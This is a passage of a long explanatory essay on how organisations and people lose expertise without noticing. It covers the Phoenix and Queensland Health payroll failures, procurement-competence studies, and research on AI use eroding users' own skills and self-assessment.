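In 2016 the Canadian government replaced its 40-year-old pay system, which covered 290,000 employees in 101 departments and agencies, with new software called Phoenix. Public Services and Procurement Canada, the department responsible, had hired IBM in 2011 to help design, customize, integrate and install it. The Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) describes how three of the department's executives ran the project.

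In 2012, IBM told the department that Phoenix would cost C$274 million to build and install, but the approved budget was C$155 million. The executives worked with IBM to shrink the project rather than ask for more money. They removed or postponed more than 100 important functions, including processing retroactive pay. They also assigned fewer people to the work and cut the interval between the two waves of the launch from seven months to two.

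The auditors checked 111 of the 984 functions the department had said it needed at launch and found that 30 were missing. Of the other 81, 20 percent had failed their tests, and the department had not retested them. So about 46 of the 111, or roughly 40 percent, were either missing or had failed their only test.

The department did not test Phoenix as a whole system. It had planned to pilot Phoenix in one department first, but in June 2015 the executives canceled the pilot because Phoenix was unstable and had major defects, and because rescheduling would have delayed the launch. If Phoenix was too unreliable for one department, that was a good reason to postpone the launch in all 101.

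Each department filled in a checklist about its readiness, and the procurement department turned the answers into dashboards. In February 2016 the dashboards showed that departments were ready. But on the previous month's checklists, departments had reported that errors in the transferred data might cause hundreds of employees to be paid incorrectly or not at all. When the auditors asked, the procurement department could not explain how it had calculated some of the dashboard scores.

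This closely fits the paperwork explanation. Anyone could have seen the problem in the checklists without knowing anything about software, but people reading the dashboards had no reason to ask for the checklists.

The department hired S.i. Systems to review whether Phoenix was ready, and in January 2016 the company concluded that Phoenix could go ahead on schedule. The Phoenix executives had helped write the interview questions and approved the list of people to interview, all of whom worked on the project. The reviewers recorded serious concerns about security and contingency plans, but these did not change their conclusion.

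A much more negative review came from the consulting firm Gartner. The Treasury Board Secretariat, which supports the government in its role as employer, had hired Gartner after hearing departments' concerns. On February 11, 2016, Gartner reported a critical risk that Phoenix would not pay people accurately and on time. It recommended starting with a few departments that had simpler payrolls and running the old system alongside the new one. The Auditor General of Canada found that the Phoenix executives did not consider these recommendations before the launch.

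The executives also had a summary of major defects that nobody had fixed, and 14 departments and agencies had raised significant concerns with the procurement department. At a meeting on January 29, the department's representatives assured more than 30 senior officials that it had solved these problems or had procedures to deal with them. On February 18 the executives told their own deputy minister, the department's top civil servant, that everything was ready. The first 34 departments and agencies switched to Phoenix six days later. Nobody recorded a formal decision to launch, and the auditors concluded that the three executives had in effect made it themselves.

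The deputy minister depended entirely on these executives for information. The department planned four internal audits of Phoenix, which would have given the deputy minister another source, but carried out none of them.

The deputy minister's ignorance fits the paperwork explanation, while the executives seem to have ignored warnings. The lost-skill explanation may also apply to the executives, because the auditors doubted that the executives fully understood how serious the problems were and concluded that they had not grasped the importance of the warnings. But the auditors concentrated on management and testing, and did not measure how well the department's staff could judge software. Executives who put the budget and schedule first might have launched Phoenix even with excellent engineers advising them.

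### The pay advisors who did not move to Miramichi

Canada did lose in-house pay expertise, and the department had figures showing the loss. As part of the same reform, the government eliminated about 1,200 jobs for pay advisors, the specialists who process pay and correct errors. It replaced them with 550 jobs at a new center in Miramichi, New Brunswick, including 460 for pay advisors. Many experienced advisors did not move, so many replacements were new to the work.

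Before the change, an advisor handled the pay files of 184 employees on average. The department expected this to rise to 200 at the new center and then to at least 400 with Phoenix. By July 2015 it knew the real figure was about 150. The center could therefore handle about 69,000 files, but it already had 92,000. The executives kept their targets, did not hire more advisors and went ahead with plans to send the center another 92,000 files.

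To reach 400 files each, the advisors would have had to become more than two and a half times as productive, using software that could not yet automate some of the work. Nobody needed special expertise to see that this was unlikely. The department had noticed the drop in capacity, but its leaders did not change their plans.

These advisors did not oversee IBM, so the figures do not measure how many of IBM's faults the department could detect. But experienced advisors knew a great deal about what a payroll system has to do, and the department made little use of that knowledge. It did not give other departments a complete list of Phoenix's functions to review. It asked only six departments and agencies to take part in the final tests by pay advisors, gave them vague instructions and did not finish the tests.

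By June 30, 2017, errors in Phoenix had left more than C$520 million in pay outstanding, counting both overpayments and underpayments. The government had expected the reform to save about C$70 million a year. The Auditor General of Canada called the project "an incomprehensible failure of project management and oversight".

### Queensland Health's payroll

The Australian state of Queensland has the clearest record of who knew what. It launched a new payroll system for its health department on March 14, 2010, and the system paid many employees wrongly or not at all. An inquiry into the project held 36 days of public hearings and examined 60 witnesses, the state's premier told parliament (Newman, 2013, *Queensland Health Payroll System Commission of Inquiry, Report*). The retired judge who led the inquiry wrote that the project might be the worst failure of public administration in Australia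 (Chesterman, 2013, *Queensland Health Payroll System Commission of Inquiry Report*).

The state had first tried to act as its own integrator. CorpTech, a technology center in the state treasury, hired many contractors to build shared payroll and finance systems for the whole government, but made little progress. In December 2007 the state made IBM the prime contractor. By October 2008 IBM had met none of the performance criteria in its contract, and the state cut the work back to the health payroll.

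That payroll was urgent because the supplier of the old system, called LATTICE, had said it would end support after June 2008. IBM had only about a month to work out what the replacement had to do. Chesterman thought the best method would have been to sit with payroll clerks and watch them work. Nobody did this, partly for lack of time, and one IBM manager assumed the health department already had the information. The department did not communicate all its requirements, and the state accepted an incomplete description of the system.

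IBM also proposed a poor starting point, the payroll system of the state's housing department, which had only a few groups of pay rules and no staff rosters. The health department had 221 groups of pay rules and complex rosters. Neither side seems to have checked properly whether the housing system was suitable. Over the next two years, IBM and the state agreed to about 220 changes to the contract, and the price of the interim payroll system rose from A$6.2 million to A$25.7 million.

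The health department arranged for proper testing. It hired the software testing firm KJ Ross and Associates, whose test manager, Brett Cowan, ran the final tests from the users' point of view. The testers recorded 2,422 defects over four rounds, including 1,003 in the third (691 of them major) and 1,007 in the fourth (805 major).

If IBM had been fixing faults faster than new ones were found, later rounds of testing should have found fewer, unless the testers had started looking much harder. IBM argued that the totals were misleading. But Cowan said about three-quarters were true defects, which would be roughly 1,800, and Chesterman accepted Cowan's evidence.

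Under the original test plan, the system could not enter or leave these tests with any unresolved major defects. The project's managers let it enter the fourth round with 11. The state and IBM also agreed to reclassify some major defects as minor. In December 2009 they changed the contract so that the system could pass with major defects if there was a plan for managing them, and declared that it had passed.

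On January 27, 2010, Cowan told the state it could either delay the launch to test the system fully or launch and accept many problems, though nobody could say how many. His tests had not been designed to cover every function, so the system probably had other serious defects he had not found. David Manfield, an expert who advised the inquiry, said of Cowan's report: "I haven't seen such an unequivocal sign of distress in a project."

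In a written reply to Cowan, the managers acknowledged a risk but thought a delay would be at least as dangerous because LATTICE might fail first. A traffic-light report from February marked the plan for managing defects green, despite a note beside it that there might not be enough time to do the work. At 7 a.m. on March 14, the project board met by telephone and approved the launch. The final brief stated that the system had met its predefined criteria, but this was possible only because the managers had relaxed the original ones.

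The Queensland case separates the explanations better than the other two because the buyer had paid someone to count the faults. The documents disclosed those faults, and Chesterman noted that nobody needed technical knowledge to understand Cowan's warning. The managers knew that the system had serious defects and launched it because they were more afraid of the old one.

Lost expertise may still have influenced that choice. The managers compared a well-documented risk in the new system with a risk in LATTICE that nobody had properly assessed. CorpTech had specialists who could maintain LATTICE at a basic level, and Janette Jones, who worked on the project for the health department, told the inquiry that LATTICE could possibly have run for another six months. A board that knew its old system better might have been willing to wait. But by then the managers also felt trapped. Tony Price, one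 of them, said he and others had twice told the head of the department, without result, that the department needed to get out of the IBM contract.

In 2013 the payroll still needed about 1,000 employees to process each fortnight's pay data, and its estimated cost over the following eight years was A$1.2 billion.

### Hired testers and weak contracts

In each case an outside firm clearly warned the agency (TurningPoint at CMS, Gartner in Canada and KJ Ross in Queensland). This is good evidence for part of the do-without view, because a buyer that cannot find the faults itself can sometimes pay someone else to find them.

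But the buyer still has to choose the right kind of check. S.i. Systems, also an outside firm, interviewed people the Canadian executives had approved and told the executives to go ahead, whereas KJ Ross ran the software. Independence alone doesn't explain the difference, since KJ Ross was also working for the agency that wanted to launch. A manager who interviews project staff learns what they believe about a system, but a failed test shows that part of it does not work.

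All three agencies also made mistakes that had little to do with engineering. CMS chose a contract that paid CGI Federal its costs plus a fixed fee, so the agency had to pay for the hours the company spent correcting defects. In 2012, CMS staff added work to that contract without the authority to do so and without the contracting officer's knowledge. In Queensland, a lawyer who reviewed the IBM contract for the inquiry found that it put too little emphasis on the results the state needed. These cases support Kelman's earlier warning that reformers neglected contract administration.

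Better contracting would not have been enough, though. A contract manager in Queensland could have refused to sign until the system description was complete, but she would have needed someone who understood the health department's payroll to tell her what was missing. The state employed people with that knowledge, as Canada did. The agencies needed to involve these experts before finalizing the design, but did not always need to hire more.

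The records fit the predictions as follows:

| Launch | Lost skill: staff could not see the trouble | Paperwork: reports looked good while files showed trouble | Ignored warnings: people had written warnings and launched anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthCare.gov | Partly. CMS misjudged the integrator's job, but many people saw that the website was in trouble. | Partly. Two demonstrations went well, but many reports were negative. | Yes. There were 18 written warnings, though few people saw all of them. |
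| Phoenix | Unclear. The executives may not have understood the warnings. | Yes. The dashboards showed that departments were ready, but their checklists did not. | Yes. The executives had warnings and did not pass them on to the deputy minister. |
| Queensland Health | Mostly no. Testers found 2,422 defects, but nobody properly assessed the old system. | Weakly. The final brief was reassuring, but the managers knew about the defects. | Yes. The managers answered the tester's warning in writing. |

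In all three cases someone saw the problem, so the loss of skill cannot have hidden it from everyone. But at CMS and in Canada, it may well have left the people in charge unable to judge what others told them.

### Launches that nobody investigated

Governments seldom hold inquiries into systems that work, so agencies that launched safely without much expertise are missing from this evidence. Suppose agencies launch 100 large systems, 80 of them without engineers who can judge the work, and 10 percent of launches fail with or without such engineers. If every failure leads to an inquiry, 8 of the 10 inquiries will find that the agency lacked expertise. Readers may conclude that the lack of expertise caused the failures, although in this example it made no difference.

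Now suppose that engineers halve the risk, so that only 5 percent of the launches with them fail. There will be 9 inquiries, and again 8 will find a lack of expertise. Someone who saw only the inquiries would find it very hard to tell these two situations apart, even though expertise is useless in one and valuable in the other.

As with the warnings at NASA, the 18 warnings at CMS are weaker evidence than they seem, because nobody has counted how often consultants predicted disaster for government systems that then worked well enough. Cowan's defect counts are stronger evidence because they describe the software itself.

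Inquiries probably also make ignored warnings look more common than missed faults, because an engineer who sees a problem may write an e-mail that investigators can find years later, while missing a problem leaves no record. Witnesses also have reasons to shape their accounts, since it is easier for an official to say that nobody told her about a problem than to admit that she did not understand it. Chesterman complained that many witnesses claimed to have forgotten important events, and that some of their answers were dishonest.

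In a fairer test, researchers would list planned launches and record, before any took place, how many faults each agency's own reviewers could find. They could then compare the agencies whose launches failed with those whose launches succeeded.

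## Whether in-house skill changes what projects cost and how late they run

Researchers can check the do-without view by comparing many contracts. If buyers with skilled staff pay as much and wait as long as buyers without them, a buyer that loses its experts without noticing has not lost much. Economists have made such comparisons for US federal offices and state highway agencies, and a research group has done something similar for subways. Their data include projects that went well, which official inquiries do not cover.

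### Rating federal offices

In *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes*, Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues (2020) studied 122,533 federal contracts for services and construction from 2010 to 2015. The buyers were 96 bureaus, which are subdivisions of agencies. The researchers measured each bureau's competence by how its employees answered a question in the government's annual staff survey, "How would you rate the overall quality of work done by your work unit?"

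Each contract's cost score is its original price divided by its final price. A contract with no overrun scores 1, and one that doubles in price scores 0.5. Delays are scored the same way.

At first sight, competence seems to do harm. These are the two agencies whose staff rated their work highest and the two whose staff rated it lowest:

| Agency | Staff rating | Cost score | Time score |
|---|---|---|---|
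| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| NASA | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Department of Veterans Affairs | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Department of Justice | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.73 |

The likely reason is that NASA and the nuclear regulator buy more complex things, which run late and over budget more often no matter who manages them. The researchers therefore needed something that affects a bureau's competence but is unrelated to how hard its contracts are, and they used employee deaths. One measure was whether a bureau had lost, through death, a white-collar employee under 50 who earned at least $50,000 that year. The other was whether any of its white-collar staff had died in the state where the contractor was working.

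When a bureau had lost someone in the contract's state through death, its competence rating was 0.14 standard deviations lower and the contract's cost score was about 0.06 lower. A standard deviation is roughly the gap between an ordinary bureau and a good one. The ratio of these drops suggests that one standard deviation of competence improves the cost score by a little under half a standard deviation. A plain comparison of bureaus, without using the deaths, gave an improvement of only 0.05 standard deviations.

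Using both measures, Decarolis and colleagues estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in a bureau's competence reduces delays by 23 percent, cost overruns by 29 percent and the number of renegotiations by about half. If every bureau had matched NASA's Glenn Research Center, which ranked near the top, the government would have saved about $2.6 billion a year.

The division is valid only if deaths affect contracts through competence alone. But a death also leaves a vacancy, and if half the damage came from the staff shortage, the true effect of competence would be half as large. The researchers reply that employees would take a shortage into account in their ratings. That may make the calculation valid, but "competence" then includes having enough people. Large bureaus are also more likely than small ones to lose someone in a given year. The main analysis adjusted for how much each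 bureau bought but not for how many people it employed, although also adjusting for the number of contracts made no difference.

The most useful comparison for a buyer losing its experts would be of the same bureau before and after the loss. When Decarolis and colleagues compared each bureau only with itself, the effect was no longer statistically significant. They attributed this to how little the ratings changed in six years, and a different analysis of longer-run changes supported their main result. Still, the study is much better evidence that competent bureaus do well than that a bureau does worse as its competence declines.

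### Competence, cooperation and skill

The survey went to employees throughout each bureau, most of whom probably never check a contractor's work. They were also rating themselves, and the average answer was 4.2 out of 5. Kruger and Dunning's experiments suggest that a unit might still rate itself well after losing its skill.

Answers to other survey questions suggest what employees meant by good work. Cooperation among colleagues accounted for 83 percent of the variation in the competence ratings. The unit's ability to recruit people with the right skills accounted for 40 percent, and it had no consistent benefit for contracts once the researchers controlled for cooperation. So the study may largely be measuring how well offices are run, and well-run offices tend to have skilled people as well. This fits Vann's point that an agency can employ the right engineer and still make decisions without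 consulting her.

The study also excluded research and development, because price and duration are poor measures of its success, and half of the contracts in the study were worth less than $87,000. It therefore provides little evidence about spacecraft such as Starliner. *Buyers' Workload and R&D Procurement Outcomes* (Giuffrida and Raiteri, 2022) examined research contracts at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, using unexpected retirements to estimate the effect of giving each contracting officer less work. With the same budget and number of purchases, one additional officer raised the chance that a contract led to a patent by 2.5 percentage points. This is evidence for having enough contracting staff, which Kelman would welcome, but not for having engineers.

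### Fifty highway agencies

State departments of transportation plan road work and pay private firms to do it. Liscow, Nober and Slattery (2024), in *Procurement and Infrastructure Costs*, asked officials and contractors about a typical job, laying an inch of asphalt on five miles of flat two-lane highway. They heard from 123 officials, covering every state, and 211 contractors. Response rates were low, about 13.5 percent for officials and 3 percent for contractors. They also collected the costs of 250 similar real projects, five from each state, which averaged $368,000 per lane-mile (one mile of one lane).

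The number of state highway employees fell by about 20 percent between 1997 and 2020, and almost 90 percent of the officials said their agency was understaffed. But about 80 percent of them rated the quality of their agency's employees as moderately or very high, while most contractors rated it as neither high nor low. Contractors are not neutral judges, since a strict inspector costs them money. Still, these responses are consistent with buyers noticing a loss of staff more easily than a loss of skill.

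States with more highway staff had cheaper roads. One more employee per 1,000 residents was associated with 26 percent lower costs, but adding that many would more than double the average state's highway staff. The estimate is also so uncertain that the true effect could be zero.

The evidence on consultants is statistically stronger but harder to interpret. Where respondents were one standard deviation more inclined to say that consultants raise costs, a lane-mile cost 19 percent more. The consultants' own fees cannot explain the difference, because the researchers counted only what the state paid the construction contractor. Respondents complained that consultants who did not know the agency drew up poor plans. Contractors then bid higher to cover the risk, and the state had to renegotiate when the plans turned out to be wrong. However, the question measured opinions of consultants, not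 how many the state hired, so people in expensive states may just be quicker to blame them.

Liscow and colleagues compared costs with 79 survey answers. About eight would pass a test at the 10 percent level by chance, so they applied a stricter standard, which most answers failed. The rating of employees' quality also failed, even though states with a neutral rating paid almost 30 percent more than states with a moderately high one. The answers that passed mostly concerned either the agency's capacity, such as how often it had to change a contract, or competition for its work. For example, states that made more effort to find bidders paid less.

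A well-run state might hire good engineers, write clear plans and attract many bidders, so a comparison of 50 states cannot show which of these lowers its costs. Liscow (2026), in *Why Is US Transportation Infrastructure So Expensive to Build?*, lists weak competition and slow permitting alongside staffing as explanations for high costs. The cost of building a mile of interstate highway tripled in the second half of the 20th century, and most of that increase came before the fall in staffing shown in the employment data.

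### Engineers within one agency

California's records help separate the effect of engineers' skill from that of good management, because engineers in one agency work under the same rules and senior managers. In *State Capacity and Infrastructure Costs*, Liscow, Slattery and Nober (2025) matched about 1,700 of the state's highway projects to the engineers who ran them. They measured an engineer's quality by how much more the engineer earned than others with the same job title that year.

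When the engineer in charge of the whole project was one standard deviation better by this measure, a mile cost 11 percent less. A better engineer in charge of construction made no clear difference to the total cost but did seem to reduce overruns slightly. By the time construction starts, the plans and the winning bid have already settled most of the price. Decarolis and colleagues likewise found that staff deaths did more harm before a contract was awarded than during the work.

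Pay is a rough measure of skill, since it also rises with experience. But the agency tends to give its more experienced engineers the larger projects, which should make those engineers look more expensive, so the true effect may be bigger than it appears.

The same study looked at retirements in California's 12 highway districts. When an additional 1 percent of a district's engineers retired, the average cost of projects awarded that year rose by 4.3 percent and the average project took almost 12 days longer. The researchers estimated that the extra costs were about six times what the state saved in pay and benefits.

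That is a surprisingly large effect, because 1 percent is only about five engineers in an average district. The researchers could produce an effect close to this size by assuming that the retirees would have run the largest projects and that their replacements were one standard deviation worse. Some of the effect may come from the extra work left to everyone else. Another possible explanation is that engineers retire to avoid difficult projects, but many leave soon after they qualify for a pension, and the results held up when the researchers adjusted for the mix of projects. Of these studies, this one comes closest to observing a buyer as it loses expertise, but it is by the same three economists as the national survey, so it is not an independent replication.

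The California results count against the strong form of the do-without view, because the staff who made the difference were engineers. But much of their value seems to have come from planning the work and putting it out to bid, tasks Kelman also wanted buyers to do well. The benefit was largest where few of the potential bidders took part, perhaps because good engineers attract more bidders.

None of these studies counted the faults that buyers missed, so they don't show what share of faults skilled buyers catch. A reviewer who rejects a badly laid road may cause a delay and a renegotiation that accepting it would have avoided. The cost figures also leave out how long the road lasts. Skilled buyers may therefore be worth more than the figures show.

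### Subways and consultants

The Transit Costs Project (2023), a research group at New York University, compares the cost of building urban rail around the world. It describes a traditional system in which the public agency's own staff supervise contractors. A newer system, which spread from Britain, Hong Kong and Singapore in the 1990s, relies more on consultants. The newer system coincided with a steep rise in costs, but it also brought in fixed prices and moved risk to contractors, so the rise could have come from any of these changes or from something else at the time.

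The first phase of New York's Second Avenue Subway opened in 2017 and cost $4.6 billion. According to *The New York Case Study Report*, it cost more per kilometer than any other subway in a database of over 900 projects. Pedestrian Observations' *Our Construction Costs Reports Are Out* (2023) reports that design and management by outside firms added 21 percent to the construction cost, compared with 7 to 8 percent on European projects. After adjusting for New York's higher labor costs, the post estimates that this difference makes the subway about 1.2 times as expensive, out of a total gap of nine or ten times. Without that difference, a subway that cost ten times as much as its European equivalent would still have cost about eight times as much.

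Weak in-house staff might also have raised other costs. The researchers, Goldwyn, Levy and colleagues, name station design, labor, risk and coordination with utilities among the main causes of high costs, and a knowledgeable buyer could have challenged some of these. Drawing on low-cost projects in Sweden, Turkey and Italy, they recommend that agencies build up their internal capacity. Case studies like these can show how a cheap project worked, but those countries differ from the United States in many other ways, and the researchers chose them because their costs were low.

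### Why one buyer cannot see the difference

A highway agency knows what it paid for a road, but not what it would have paid with better engineers. In Liscow and colleagues' sample, South Carolina paid $376,000 per lane-mile and neighboring Georgia paid $189,000. An official in South Carolina who sees several bids, picks the lowest and finishes on budget has no obvious reason to think anything is wrong.

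Agencies usually judge a project by its overrun, which leaves out the price the contractor first bid. They also tend to estimate costs from their own earlier projects. Suppose an agency's plans get vaguer as its engineers leave, and bids rise by 4 percent a year as a result. If the agency bases each estimate on the previous year's prices, no project will exceed its estimate by more than about 4 percent. But after ten years, the agency will be paying 48 percent more than it needed to.

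This can happen even if every report is accurate and managers listen to their staff, so it adds to the three explanations. It also makes lost skill harder to notice, because the people most likely to remember that a mile of road used to cost less have left.

Random variation in costs also makes the difference hard to notice. California completes about 60 resurfacing projects a year, at an average cost of $456,000 a mile, with a standard deviation of $785,000. The yearly average could easily move by 20 or 30 percent by chance, so an 11 percent rise caused by weaker engineers would not stand out. Individual engineers are just as hard to judge. In an early analysis of 139 construction engineers, who averaged only about eight projects each, Liscow and colleagues found that an engineer one standard deviation better than average seemed to cut costs by more than half. After they corrected for chance,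 the reduction was about 3 percent.

Comparing buyers helps only if someone adjusts for how difficult their projects are. Otherwise NASA looks like a worse buyer than the Department of Justice, and an official in South Carolina can dismiss a comparison with Georgia by saying that its roads are different. The data are also hard to get. The federal government helps pay for state highways but does not generally require states to report what each project cost, so Liscow and colleagues had to gather the figures state by state, often through public records requests.

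## Whether people notice when AI use weakens their own skill

Someone who works with AI is like a buyer who relies on a contractor, and has much the same difficulty as a highway agency that cannot tell how much money better engineers would have saved it. She sees the finished work, but not how well she would have done or checked it on her own.

As early as 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of automation* that the more a machine can do, the more its operators lose the skill and awareness to take over from it, leaving them least prepared when they are most needed. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply this argument to AI agents, programs that carry out many steps on their own, and contend that people who oversee agents for long enough get worse at overseeing them.

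*Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* (Macnamara, Berber and colleagues, 2024) suggests why people might not notice that AI use is weakening their skills. A surgeon who stops operating knows that she is out of practice. If she instead operates every day with an AI assistant, she might not notice, because she loses practice in only some skills, such as finding her way through complicated anatomy, and her operations keep succeeding.

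Macnamara and colleagues knew of no research on how AI assistants affect their users' skills, so they drew on studies of older automation. In one, Casner and colleagues tested pilots who had trained to fly by hand and then spent most of their careers using autopilot. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls fairly well, but they had become much worse at keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognizing instrument failures. This is evidence of lost skill, but whether the pilots knew about the loss is a separate question. Researchers have usually studied either skill loss or people's awareness of it, not both.

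### Colonoscopies without AI in Poland and Norway

Colonoscopy is one of the few tasks for which researchers have measured experts' unaided performance before and after the experts started using AI. The doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer, and the AI marks suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced such a system in late 2021. From then on, the AI switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others.

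In the three months before the AI became available, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

This figure, called the adenoma detection rate, is the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma. It is not the share of adenomas they found, because nobody knows how many they missed. The rate could fall because doctors searched less well or because their patients were healthier. The later patients were slightly younger and more of them were men, but the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking, so they could not adjust for that. That matters because the clinics' workload nearly doubled,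 from 795 colonoscopies to 1,382, after Poland suspended its screening program and the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the extra work, rather than the AI, might explain the result. The doctors also found about as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before, so they may have missed mainly the less dangerous ones.

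Budzyń and colleagues did not report whether the doctors noticed any change, but the change would have been hard to notice. Each doctor did about 40 unaided colonoscopies in each period, and would have found adenomas in about 11 patients at the earlier rate and about 9 at the later rate. Chance alone could easily shift either number by three.

Her managers could also have been misled by looking only at the later period. Colonoscopies with AI then found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, against 22.4 percent without it, so the AI seemed to be helping. They would have had to check the earlier records to see that the same doctors had once found adenomas in 28.4 percent of patients without AI. Even the researchers told The Hospitalist that they had expected a small effect at most.

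A Norwegian trial had a more reassuring result. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of patients in whom a doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimeters across. For the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3 percent before using AI and 27.2 percent after they stopped. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 percent to 39.5 percent with AI, then fell to 36.3 percent without it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found that neither group was clearly better or worse after using AI than before.

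The two studies may not conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, but the Norwegians had stopped. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and focused when they work without it. If so, the Polish doctors may have kept their skill but used less of it on days without AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that this effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. But the Norwegian trial was too small to rule out a real loss of skill. Its results for experienced doctors are consistent with a fall from 28 percent to about 23 percent.

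So far, there is little evidence that AI deskills experienced clinicians. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence in only one study, the Polish one.

### Learning with AI's help

The evidence is stronger for people still learning, because researchers can randomly assign them to work with or without AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library (a package of ready-made code), some with an AI assistant and some without. All of them then took a quiz without AI.

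Developers who had used AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz, and the others averaged 67 percent, according to Anthropic. The gap was widest on debugging questions, which are about why a piece of code does not work and are the closest to what a buyer's reviewer does. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could easily be chance. Developers who handed the whole task to the AI had the lowest scores. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) points out that this comparison is only descriptive. The developers chose how to work, and the weaker ones may have delegated more.

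Good results with AI can also hide poor learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial with about 1,000 high-school students, some of whom practiced mathematics with a tutor based on the AI model GPT-4. They scored 48 percent higher in practice than students who worked without AI, but 17 percent lower on a later exam taken without AI. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought the tutor was working very well.

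Some of the damage may again be to effort rather than skill. Liu and colleagues gave people 12 fraction problems, with or without an AI assistant, and then three more without it. People who had used the assistant solved 57 percent of the final problems, compared with 73 percent for the others, ActuIA reports. The effect appeared after about ten minutes of AI use, and those who lost the assistant were also more likely to give up, according to heise online's *Study*. Adults are unlikely to forget fractions that quickly, so they may well have become less willing to persist. People who had used the AI for hints or explanations did no worse than people who never had it.

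AI can also improve a skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes another trial, in which 968 people practiced responding to others with empathy while an AI judged their attempts and guided them. They improved by almost one standard deviation on most measures. These people did the work themselves and the AI reviewed it, whereas a buyer reviews work done by someone else.

### An accounting firm's seven years of reliance

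The clearest case of people failing to notice a loss comes from an accounting firm in northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, call it AccComp to protect its identity. One of its services was keeping track of clients' buildings, vehicles and machinery. Companies spread the cost of these assets over several years, and the country's tax and accounting rules often assign different amounts to the same year. Someone has to record the difference, or errors build up for years and are hard to trace.

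AccComp's accountants did much of this by hand until 2008, when the firm bought software that did it for them. The software followed fixed rules and was simpler than today's AI, but it was very reliable. It calculated the figures, kept up with changes in the law and produced reports that looked just like the tax office's own form. It could also explain its calculations, though the accountants rarely used this feature.

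Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain what happened next with four feedback loops. In the "mindfulness loop", accountants who find a task burdensome pay close attention to it and become more skilled, which slowly makes the task less burdensome. In the "reliance loop", they hand the task to the software, which reduces the burden immediately.

Reliance also sets off the "individual skill-erosion loop". Because the software keeps getting things right, the accountants develop automation complacency, which means they assume that all is well without knowing whether it is. They then pay less attention, so their skills fade and the task becomes harder to do by hand. That gives them even more reason to rely on the software.

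In the "organizational skill-erosion loop", the software saves time and prevents errors, so the firm does better. Managers see no problem and do little to make the accountants keep up their skills. The accountants then pay even less attention, and their skills fade further.

Both skill-erosion loops can run when the software makes no mistakes, and they probably run faster then. One accountant insisted that there had been no danger because "it worked. It worked!" The accountants at AccComp stopped following what the software did, keeping up with the tax rules and checking the reports for which they were legally responsible. When the tax office had a question, one accountant copied and pasted the software's suggested answer.

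The software also removed an outside test of the accountants' understanding. The tax office used to query the firm's reports regularly, which must have shown the accountants where they were going wrong. Once the reports were accurate, the queries almost stopped, and this would have happened whether or not the accountants still understood the figures.

Management made one accountant responsible for attending outside courses and passing on what she learned, but it only encouraged the others to attend and never tested them. One recalled that she often stopped listening at the internal sessions because the software already handled everything.

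In 2015 senior managers decided to replace the software with a single system for all accounting. They did not realize how much the old software did or how far the accountants had come to depend on it. The accountant responsible for keeping up the firm's knowledge disliked the decision and soon left. Some months later, the tax office and clients began asking about mismatches in the balance sheets. Nobody had recorded the differences between the tax and accounting figures, because nobody had known the old software was doing so. AccComp had to call in consultants from the software's maker. When the head of the unit asked an accountant where some numbers in a tax report came from, the accountant said they came from the software's report.

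The firm then made training compulsory. The accountants studied the tax rules and used old files to work out how the software had done its calculations. By mid-2017 their skills were clearly improving.

This case is good evidence that a whole organization can lose a skill without noticing, and it fits both the lost-skill and paperwork explanations. But it covers only one firm, and nobody tested the accountants before or after the loss. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues held 25 interviews with 16 people, starting in November 2016. By then the interviewees knew how things had turned out, and those who had occasional doubts in 2012 may have forgotten them.

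Supporters of the do-without view could also point out that the arrangement served AccComp well for seven years. The reports were correct, and the accountants had time for other work. The harm came when managers gave up the software without knowing what they would have to replace.

### How well people judge the work they do with AI

People can misjudge AI's effect on their work even while they are doing it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes a trial run in early 2025 by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The programmers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 percent. Afterward they thought it had cut their time by 20 percent, but it had increased it by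 19 percent.

If a task would take two hours without AI, a programmer using AI would believe it took 1 hour 36 minutes when it really took about 2 hours 23 minutes. The programmers could not easily discover this because each did a given task only once and never saw how long it would have taken the other way.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that the true slowdown could have been anything from about zero to 42 percent, which still rules out a 20 percent gain. The slowdown had disappeared by METR's follow-up in late 2025, when the nine programmers who returned took about 18 percent less time with AI, although METR warned that the people and tasks may not have been typical. Anyone who still believed in a 20 percent gain by then would have been roughly right, without having become any better at judging AI's effect on speed.

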